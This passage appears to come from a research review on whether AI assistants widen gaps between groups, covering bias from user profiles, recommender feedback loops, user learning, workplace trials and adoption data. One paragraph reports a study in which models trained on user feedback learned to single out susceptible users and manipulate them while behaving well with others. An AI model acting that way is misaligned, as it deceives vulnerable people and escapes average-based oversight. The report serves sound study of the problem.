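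Effects are much smaller when a model has to work out who the user is. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed real people's earlier conversations, instead of invented biographies, before questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics. They tested three models, the newest being Qwen3.6 27B. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On yes-or-no questions, the most distant groups received different answers to at most about 2.5 out of 50.

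Individual conversations affected the advice far more than group membership did, and could change a recommended salary by up to $20,000. The topics users had discussed predicted the advice better than their personal traits did. A larger model, Kimi K2.6, did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of seven traits, gender and command of English.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a stated identity gives the model information about the user that a single chat usually does not. A real assistant's memory falls between these two cases, since it draws on many conversations and may turn them into explicit statements, such as a note that the user left school at 15 and is learning English. Neplenbroek and colleagues used one conversation at a time, so their reassuring result may not hold for an assistant with months of notes.

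Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, asked four models, including GPT-4o, for feedback on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. They submitted each essay several times and changed only a sentence about the student, giving the kind of information schools often have on file. When that sentence said the student was learning English, the comments concentrated on spelling, grammar and vocabulary. Without it, the same essay drew more comments about evidence and argument. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian or female received more praise and less criticism than those described as white or male.

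To measure the shift, the team picked the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each label and counted how often they occurred. The count left out common function words and words specific to the essay topic. The words typical of feedback for English learners made up 4.9% of the rest when the prompt gave no label and 8.7% when it described an English learner. Some increase was inevitable, because the team chose the words by comparing the same sets of comments. The instructions also asked the models to address "the student's needs", which encourages them to use the label, though the essay itself should show whether a student needs help with spelling. First names that suggest a particular race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects.

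The study did not test whether students learned less. If they did, this would be a clear case of tailoring that widens a gap, because the students who most need practice building an argument would get the least advice about it.

A shared model can also learn to single out a small group without a stored profile. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded manipulative replies. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Preference collapse harms a minority by ignoring what it wants, but in this case the harm came from training the models to earn the minority's high ratings. Average scores, or spot checks on typical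 users, would miss this manipulation.

### The closest earlier test: recommender systems

Online shops and film services have tailored their suggestions to individuals for decades, so they offer the longest record of what happens to light users. In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021), Li, Chen and colleagues divided customers by how active they were and found that a small group of active users got much better recommendations than the inactive majority. The team then re-ranked the suggestions under a rule that limited the difference in quality between the groups. This narrowed the gap and also improved the average, because most customers were in the group with worse recommendations.

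In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated rounds in which software recommended items, simulated users accepted some of them, and the software retrained on the result. Popular items became more dominant, and users' recorded tastes grew more alike. The effect was generally stronger for the minority group, which in their film data was women. The recommendations were all personalized, so tailoring alone does not stop the majority's taste from spreading.

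There are theoretical reasons to expect something similar from the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's assistants. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses transformers that recommend items and shows that they can turn small differences in how often items occur into larger differences in how often people see them. This resembles the urn with g above 1. The same effect can occur within one person's history. For example, someone who chose formal letters six times out of ten might get them nine times out of ten. The analysis does not compare groups of users.

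Some of this should carry over to assistants, which also have little data on light users and may also retrain on choices shaped by their own earlier output. In OPPO's trial, ordinary click training raised the click rate of active users and lowered that of inactive ones. This also suggests that the effect carries over, but the trial involved suggestions, so it was close to a recommender itself.

But an assistant's user can ask for a friendlier letter, whereas a film service has to guess a newcomer's taste from a handful of clicks. One such request may be as informative as dozens of ratings, and an assistant trained on enough letters can interpret "friendlier" without data from other users. Many requests, such as finding the month in which the roof began to leak, also have a right answer that doesn't depend on taste. The gap between heavy and light users should therefore be smaller for assistants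 than for recommenders, at least for people who know what they want and can say so.

Some users can tell an assistant what they want better than others can. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation: Measuring the Effect of Non-Native English*, took real requests for writing help, rewrote them at different levels of fluency, and gave them to 34 models with downloadable weights. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their replies, but they did mirror the vocabulary and rhetoric of the request, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. A tenant who asks for help with a letter in a second language may therefore get a worse letter than a fluent writer would.

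## Do the groups that start ahead gain more from using assistants?

A group's lead could also grow because its members get better at using the assistant. Someone who has used one for a year may know which tasks it handles well, how much background to give it and when to distrust an answer. If that skill brings better results, and better results lead to more practice, the lead keeps growing. This doesn't depend on the developer training on conversations, so opt-outs and business contracts don't prevent it. An accountant whose employer has switched off Claude's rating buttons has no influence on the shared model but can still get better at using it with every letter and spreadsheet.

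### Do people get better at using Claude?

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for this kind of learning in Claude conversations from one week in February 2026. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than other users.

Requests about AI research, manuscript revisions and startup fundraising came from the users with the longest average tenure, while requests for haikus, sports scores and party food came from the newest. When Anthropic compared conversations only within the same narrow type of task, the gap in success fell to about 3 points. When it also adjusted for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country, the gap was about 4 points. Easier tasks and richer countries therefore do not fully explain why experienced users succeed more often.

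That still leaves several explanations besides learning. Early adopters may have been more skilled from their first day. Tenure also measures time since sign-up, not use, so someone who opened an account last summer and didn't use it until February counts as experienced. And since Claude judges whether a request succeeded, some of the gap could come from experienced users writing requests whose success is easier to recognise.

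Anthropic also cannot observe people who have left. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed 70% of the time, the other half succeed 50% of the time, and nobody improves. Once 57% of the weaker half have quit, the success rate of those who remain is 4 percentage points higher than that of new arrivals. That is a high rate of quitting, but most groups of new users on OpenRouter also drifted away from the model they had tried.

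Even if the whole gap came from learning, newcomers could still catch up. Suppose practice can raise anyone's success rate by at most 10 percentage points, and people make half of their remaining gain every six months. Someone with a six-month head start would lead a newcomer by 5 points at first, 2.5 points after six months and 1.25 points after a year. The lead would last only if there were always something new to learn, for instance because each new version of the assistant adds abilities that experienced users discover first. Anthropic compared only two groups, users with more and less than six months of experience, so its success figures cannot show whether improvement slows with experience. Its next report, in June 2026, covered other questions.

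In the same release, Anthropic (2026) estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each request and each reply. Replies required about one year more than requests on average, and the two levels were strongly correlated (0.87). In the earlier *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) had taken a similar pattern as a sign that countries with more educated populations may benefit more from Claude, regardless of how many people use it. This is a reasonable suspicion, but a reply that is harder to read is not necessarily better. For example, a tenant who asks a plain question about a leaking roof probably wants a plain answer.

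### Chess players who study their defeats

Chess players were learning from computers long before people used chatbots. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert used data on 52,000 players from a large online chess platform to study when they ask for computer feedback and how they play afterwards.

Most players were far more likely to seek feedback after a success than after a failure, even though feedback on successes made their later play worse and feedback on failures made it better. Stronger players sought feedback more often than weaker players, were far more likely to seek it after a failure, and gained more from it. Access to the same tool therefore widened the gap between them.

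This is close to cumulative advantage in the strict sense, because being good at chess made people better at improving. It also shows that counting requests can be a misleading way to measure a group's use, since two players who each ask for ten analyses a month can learn very different amounts, depending on which games they choose.

The comparison with assistants is imperfect because a chess program's evaluation is almost never wrong enough to mislead an amateur, and the program doesn't flatter. An assistant asked why a job application failed may reassure the user or guess. Its users need enough judgment to ask about the right thing and to recognise a bad answer, which should favour people who already know the subject.

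### A call centre where beginners gained most

In customer support, the agents who started behind gained most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents as their company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell slightly. With the tool, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

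The tool had learned from past chats which replies tended to work, so it passed on to beginners much of what the best agents already did. The best agents strongly influenced the tool but gained almost nothing from it. This is the opposite of the loop in which a group's influence brings it better service.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) groups this result with experiments on coding and writing in which less skilled workers also tended to gain more, and contrasts it with studies in which skilled people gained more. In a university debate competition, for example, the more able students made better use of the information the AI gave them.

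### What separates the two kinds of result?

Whether the groups that start ahead gain more seems to depend partly on how much work remains after the assistant replies. A support agent gets a sentence that fits the customer's problem and can send it unchanged. An AI business adviser leaves much more to the user. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya such an adviser over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no clear difference, because businesses that had been doing well improved and those that had been doing badly got worse.

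All the owners who were given the adviser used the same technology, so the difference must come from their circumstances, what they asked, or what they did with the advice. If an assistant suggests advertising, lowering prices or starting to sell cold drinks, the owner has to work out which suits the shop and then find the money for it. Bad advice also does more harm in a shop than in a call centre, where an agent can ignore a poor suggestion and type something else.

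Results depend even more on the user when the assistant is a tutor, because students have to do the learning themselves. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, with the largest gains among stronger students. With an average gain that large, weaker students may have improved too, so the gap may have widened without anyone losing, unlike in Kenya. Effort may be one reason stronger students gained more. Aouad and colleagues cite another study of mathematics learning in which more able students gained more from AI because they did more work of their own alongside it.

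Aouad and colleagues set out a model that can produce both patterns. What a person achieves depends on a total input:

x = e + h(s, a)

Here e is the person's effort, s is their skill, a is how much the AI helps, and h describes how skill and help combine. We can compare two people who put in the same effort but have skills of 1 and 9.

If help can replace skill, then h = s + a, and 4 units of help raise the two people from 1 and 9 to 5 and 13. The absolute gap stays at 8, while the ratio falls from 9 to 2.6. If help is worth little without skill, one possible formula is h = √(s × a). With 4 units of help, h is 2 for the first person and 6 for the second. With 16 units it is 4 and 12, so better AI doubles the absolute gap from 4 to 8 while the ratio stays at 3. The call centre looks more like the first case and the Kenyan businesses more like the second, although the square-root formula cannot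 represent advice that leaves someone worse off.

People can also work less when they get help, which matters if they learn through effort. In a randomized trial that Aouad and colleagues describe, software developers learned to use a new Python library with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of what they had learned. Developers using AI kept their skills if they asked conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand, but not if they handed over the work.

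When the model includes learning from effort and an AI that sometimes fails, people can split into two groups. Without AI, skilled people in the model need less effort, which gives the unskilled a chance to catch up. This can reverse once the AI gives enough help, because people who can tell when its output is wrong have reason to keep working on it, while others accept what they get. The first group learns more and becomes better at judging the AI, so the gap widens. Aouad and colleagues compare this to the Matthew effect. They prove that it can happen in one particular form of the model, but they don't show that it is happening among real users.

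In Anthropic's June survey, however, people who handed whole tasks to Claude were as likely as others to feel that they were learning more. The survey recorded people's own impressions, whereas the developers in the Python trial took a test, and Anthropic points out that such impressions do not rule out a loss of skill.

The two kinds of result also differ partly because researchers measured different things. The call-centre study counted what agents produced while the tool was running, whereas chess games and mathematics tests measure what people can do by themselves. An assistant could therefore narrow the gap in finished work while widening the gap in skill between the same two people. The gap in finished work may matter more if the assistant is always available, but the gap in skill matters more in an examination or during an outage.

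None of these experiments covers people who do not use the tool. Suppose an assistant saves each beginner who uses it 20 minutes a day and each expert 10, but only 25% of beginners use it, compared with 60% of experts. Averaged over users and non-users, beginners save 5 minutes a day and experts save 6. An assistant that narrows the gap among its users can therefore widen it in the whole population, depending on what share of each group uses it.

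### Use in richer and poorer countries

Microsoft estimates how many people use any generative AI product and compares the Global North with the Global South, its terms for roughly the richer and the poorer countries. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for the first quarter of 2026 come from its next report. The second-quarter figures come from two news reports: IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), in Chinese, and RYT9's summary of Microsoft's findings (2026), in Thai. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

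| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The absolute gap in use between the two regions has grown in every period. The ratio rose from 1.75 to 1.79 around the turn of the year, slightly more than rounding could explain, and then stayed about the same. In the second quarter of 2026, use grew by about 5% of its previous level in both regions.

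The last figure for the South, 16.2%, is somewhat uncertain because it comes from IT之家. That report gives the United Arab Emirates' rate as 70.1%, the same as in the previous quarter, while RYT9 gives 73.3%. But 16.2% is consistent with the world average of 18.8% that both reports give, because it implies that the North has about a fifth of the population, as the figures for earlier periods do.

Whether the leaders or the laggards seem to be growing faster again depends on the measure. In the second half of 2025, the ten countries with the largest percentage-point increases were all high-income economies. Microsoft's list of the countries whose rates grew fastest in relative terms between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 includes Thailand, Mongolia, Laos and Cambodia. Thailand's rate grew by more than a third, but was still only 13.4% in the second quarter of 2026, less than half the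 average for the North.

Microsoft bases its estimates on data that its own products send back, then adjusts for device and operating-system market shares, internet access and population. The estimates depend more on those adjustments in places where most people go online with phones that don't run Microsoft software. Small changes in the gap are less reliable than the gap itself.

### How much of the widening is just a delay?

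A gap between regions can widen without any feedback. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few people are left to adopt them. If two regions follow the same curve but one starts later, the absolute gap between them first grows and then shrinks.

One simple S-curve is the logistic curve, in which the odds of using the technology (users divided by non-users) multiply by the same factor every year. In late 2025 the odds were 0.328 in the North and 0.164 in the South, almost exactly two to one. If both regions moved along the same logistic curve from there, the odds would always stay at two to one, and the gap would develop like this:

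| Use in the North | Use in the South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | 11 |
| 50% | 33% | 17 |
| 75% | 60% | 15 |
| 90% | 82% | 8 |

On this curve, 16.8% of people in the South should be using AI when 28.8% in the North do. Microsoft's figure is 16.2%. The gap grew by 2.0 points between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and the delay alone would produce about 1.4 points of that growth. A self-feeding process, or anything else that holds the South back, would have to explain the remaining 0.6 points.

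Many other differences between the regions could explain the gap in AI use. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing each region's rate of AI use in early 2026 by its rate of internet access gives about 31% of people online in the North and 23% in the South, which lowers the ratio between them from 1.79 to 1.30. People in the South are also less likely to have electricity or basic digital skills. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak management and institutions. These differences predate ChatGPT and could keep rates of AI use unequal for years, even if assistants served everyone equally well.

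The South's curve may also level off lower, because a logistic curve ends at 100% only if everybody eventually uses AI, and people without electricity cannot. The gap would then eventually stop shrinking, but again not because early users had gained anything from their lead.

### American states draw together

Anthropic uses a narrower measure, Claude use per person. Its usage index divides a place's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark's index is 2.1, for example, so its share of Claude use is about twice its share of that population.

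Differences in Claude use per person among American states are shrinking. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when use per person is equal in every state and rises towards 1 as use becomes concentrated, fell from 0.37 in August 2025 to 0.32 in November. *Economic primitives* fits a model in which the ratio of each state's use per person to the average moves towards 1. The logarithm of that ratio shrinks to about 77% of its size every three months. Under this model, a state that used Claude twice as much as average would use it 1.7 times as much after three months and 1.3 times as much after a year.

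Random error can exaggerate this kind of estimate. A state whose index was too high in August by chance will probably have a lower index in November, even if nobody there has changed their habits. The falling Gini coefficient is better evidence, since random errors of the same size in both months would not make the states look more equal.

With data up to February 2026, Anthropic found that differences in use between states were still shrinking, but more slowly. It had first estimated that the states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, and now estimated five to nine. The top five states' share of use per person fell from 30% to 24% between August and February.

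Differences between countries, by contrast, barely changed from August to November 2025. By February 2026, use had become slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of use per person rising from 45% to 48%. It is too early to call one small change over a few months a trend.

Different things predict use of Claude across countries and across US states, so comparing the two may not show that a lead in using assistants disappears inside a rich country and grows between countries. Use largely follows income per person across countries, but across states it follows the kind of work people do, and the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation. Americans in different states can also buy the same subscription in the same currency, and most of them write to Claude in the same language.

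The states' measured use may have converged partly because programmers switched products. The state breakdown covers Claude.ai, the consumer service. Over the same months, programmers were moving their work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which *Learning curves* counts separately under Anthropic's programming interface. If many programmers in Washington or Virginia switched, those states' measured use would fall towards the average while their actual use rose. Many new users with everyday questions also arrived around February, and personal use across Claude.ai rose from 35% of conversations in November to 42% in February.

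New users can also make a country appear to fall behind in what it does with AI. In poorer countries, Claude has few users and many of them are programmers and students, so the average request may be more complex than in a country where millions of people ask about recipes. As use spreads, that average should fall, even if the early users remain as skilled as before.

### ChatGPT's growth among women and in poorer countries

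OpenAI's data on ChatGPT look more like women catching up. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) estimated users' gender from their first names. Among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by the middle of 2025.

They also found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The gap in the share of people using it can still widen. For example, if use doubles from 2% of the population in a poor country and grows by a quarter from 30% in a rich one, the gap grows from 28 to 33.5 percentage points.

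Faster growth in poorer countries should reduce Microsoft's ratio, but it has not fallen. The two companies measure different things. OpenAI's figure covers one product and compares the lowest-income countries with the highest-income ones. Microsoft's Global South includes a much wider range of countries, and its figure covers any generative AI product, including the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China, and that people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which removes one barrier for users with little money. But African users' feedback to DeepSeek cannot improve ChatGPT's service for them, so a region can catch up in its use of AI without gaining any influence over the American assistants.

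Even when equal numbers of men and women use an assistant, they may also use it differently, which a count of accounts would not show. Only 12% of the roughly 9,700 people in Anthropic's June survey data were women, but the survey excluded infrequent users and is not representative, so this is a poor estimate of women's share of Claude's users. After adjusting for occupation, the share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, and women delegated whole tasks to Claude less often, by 7.3 points. Women spent more active time in the chat product.

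It is unclear whether women lose out because of this. If the largest gains come from delegating work, men would benefit more. But *Learning curves* found that longer-standing users, who succeeded more often, tended to work through a task with Claude instead of handing it over. In the Python trial, the developers who stayed involved learned more than those who delegated, so the women in the survey may be using Claude in a way that preserves their skills.

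### Separating the head start from the people who had it

Usage trends cannot show why a gap changes, because early and late users differ in many other ways. Women's share of ChatGPT's users could have risen because the product improved, because friends recommended it, or because most of the men who wanted it already had it. The gap between countries could have widened because early users learned more, because people in richer countries had better internet connections, or because poorer countries are following the same adoption curve later. Early users can also pull further ahead in skill while newcomers narrow the gap in user numbers.

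A developer could test for learning by assigning the head start at random, as van de Rijt and colleagues did with donations on Kickstarter. The developer might give half the people on a waiting list a free subscription now and the other half the same subscription six months later. On the day the second half joined, both halves would get the same tasks and the same model. Human judges would assess the results without knowing who had started first. Any difference between the halves would come from the extra six months, as long as the comparison included people who had stopped using the assistant.

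Following both halves for another year would show whether the latecomers caught up. The developer would also need to record how much each person used the assistant, since a lead in skill keeps growing by itself only if it leads to more practice. If the developer sorted the results by people's schooling and by how well they did the tasks before the trial, it could also check whether six months of practice helps those who start ahead more than those who start behind. That would test whether gaps widen among people who all have access, which neither Microsoft's usage figures nor Anthropic's comparison of old and new accounts can do.
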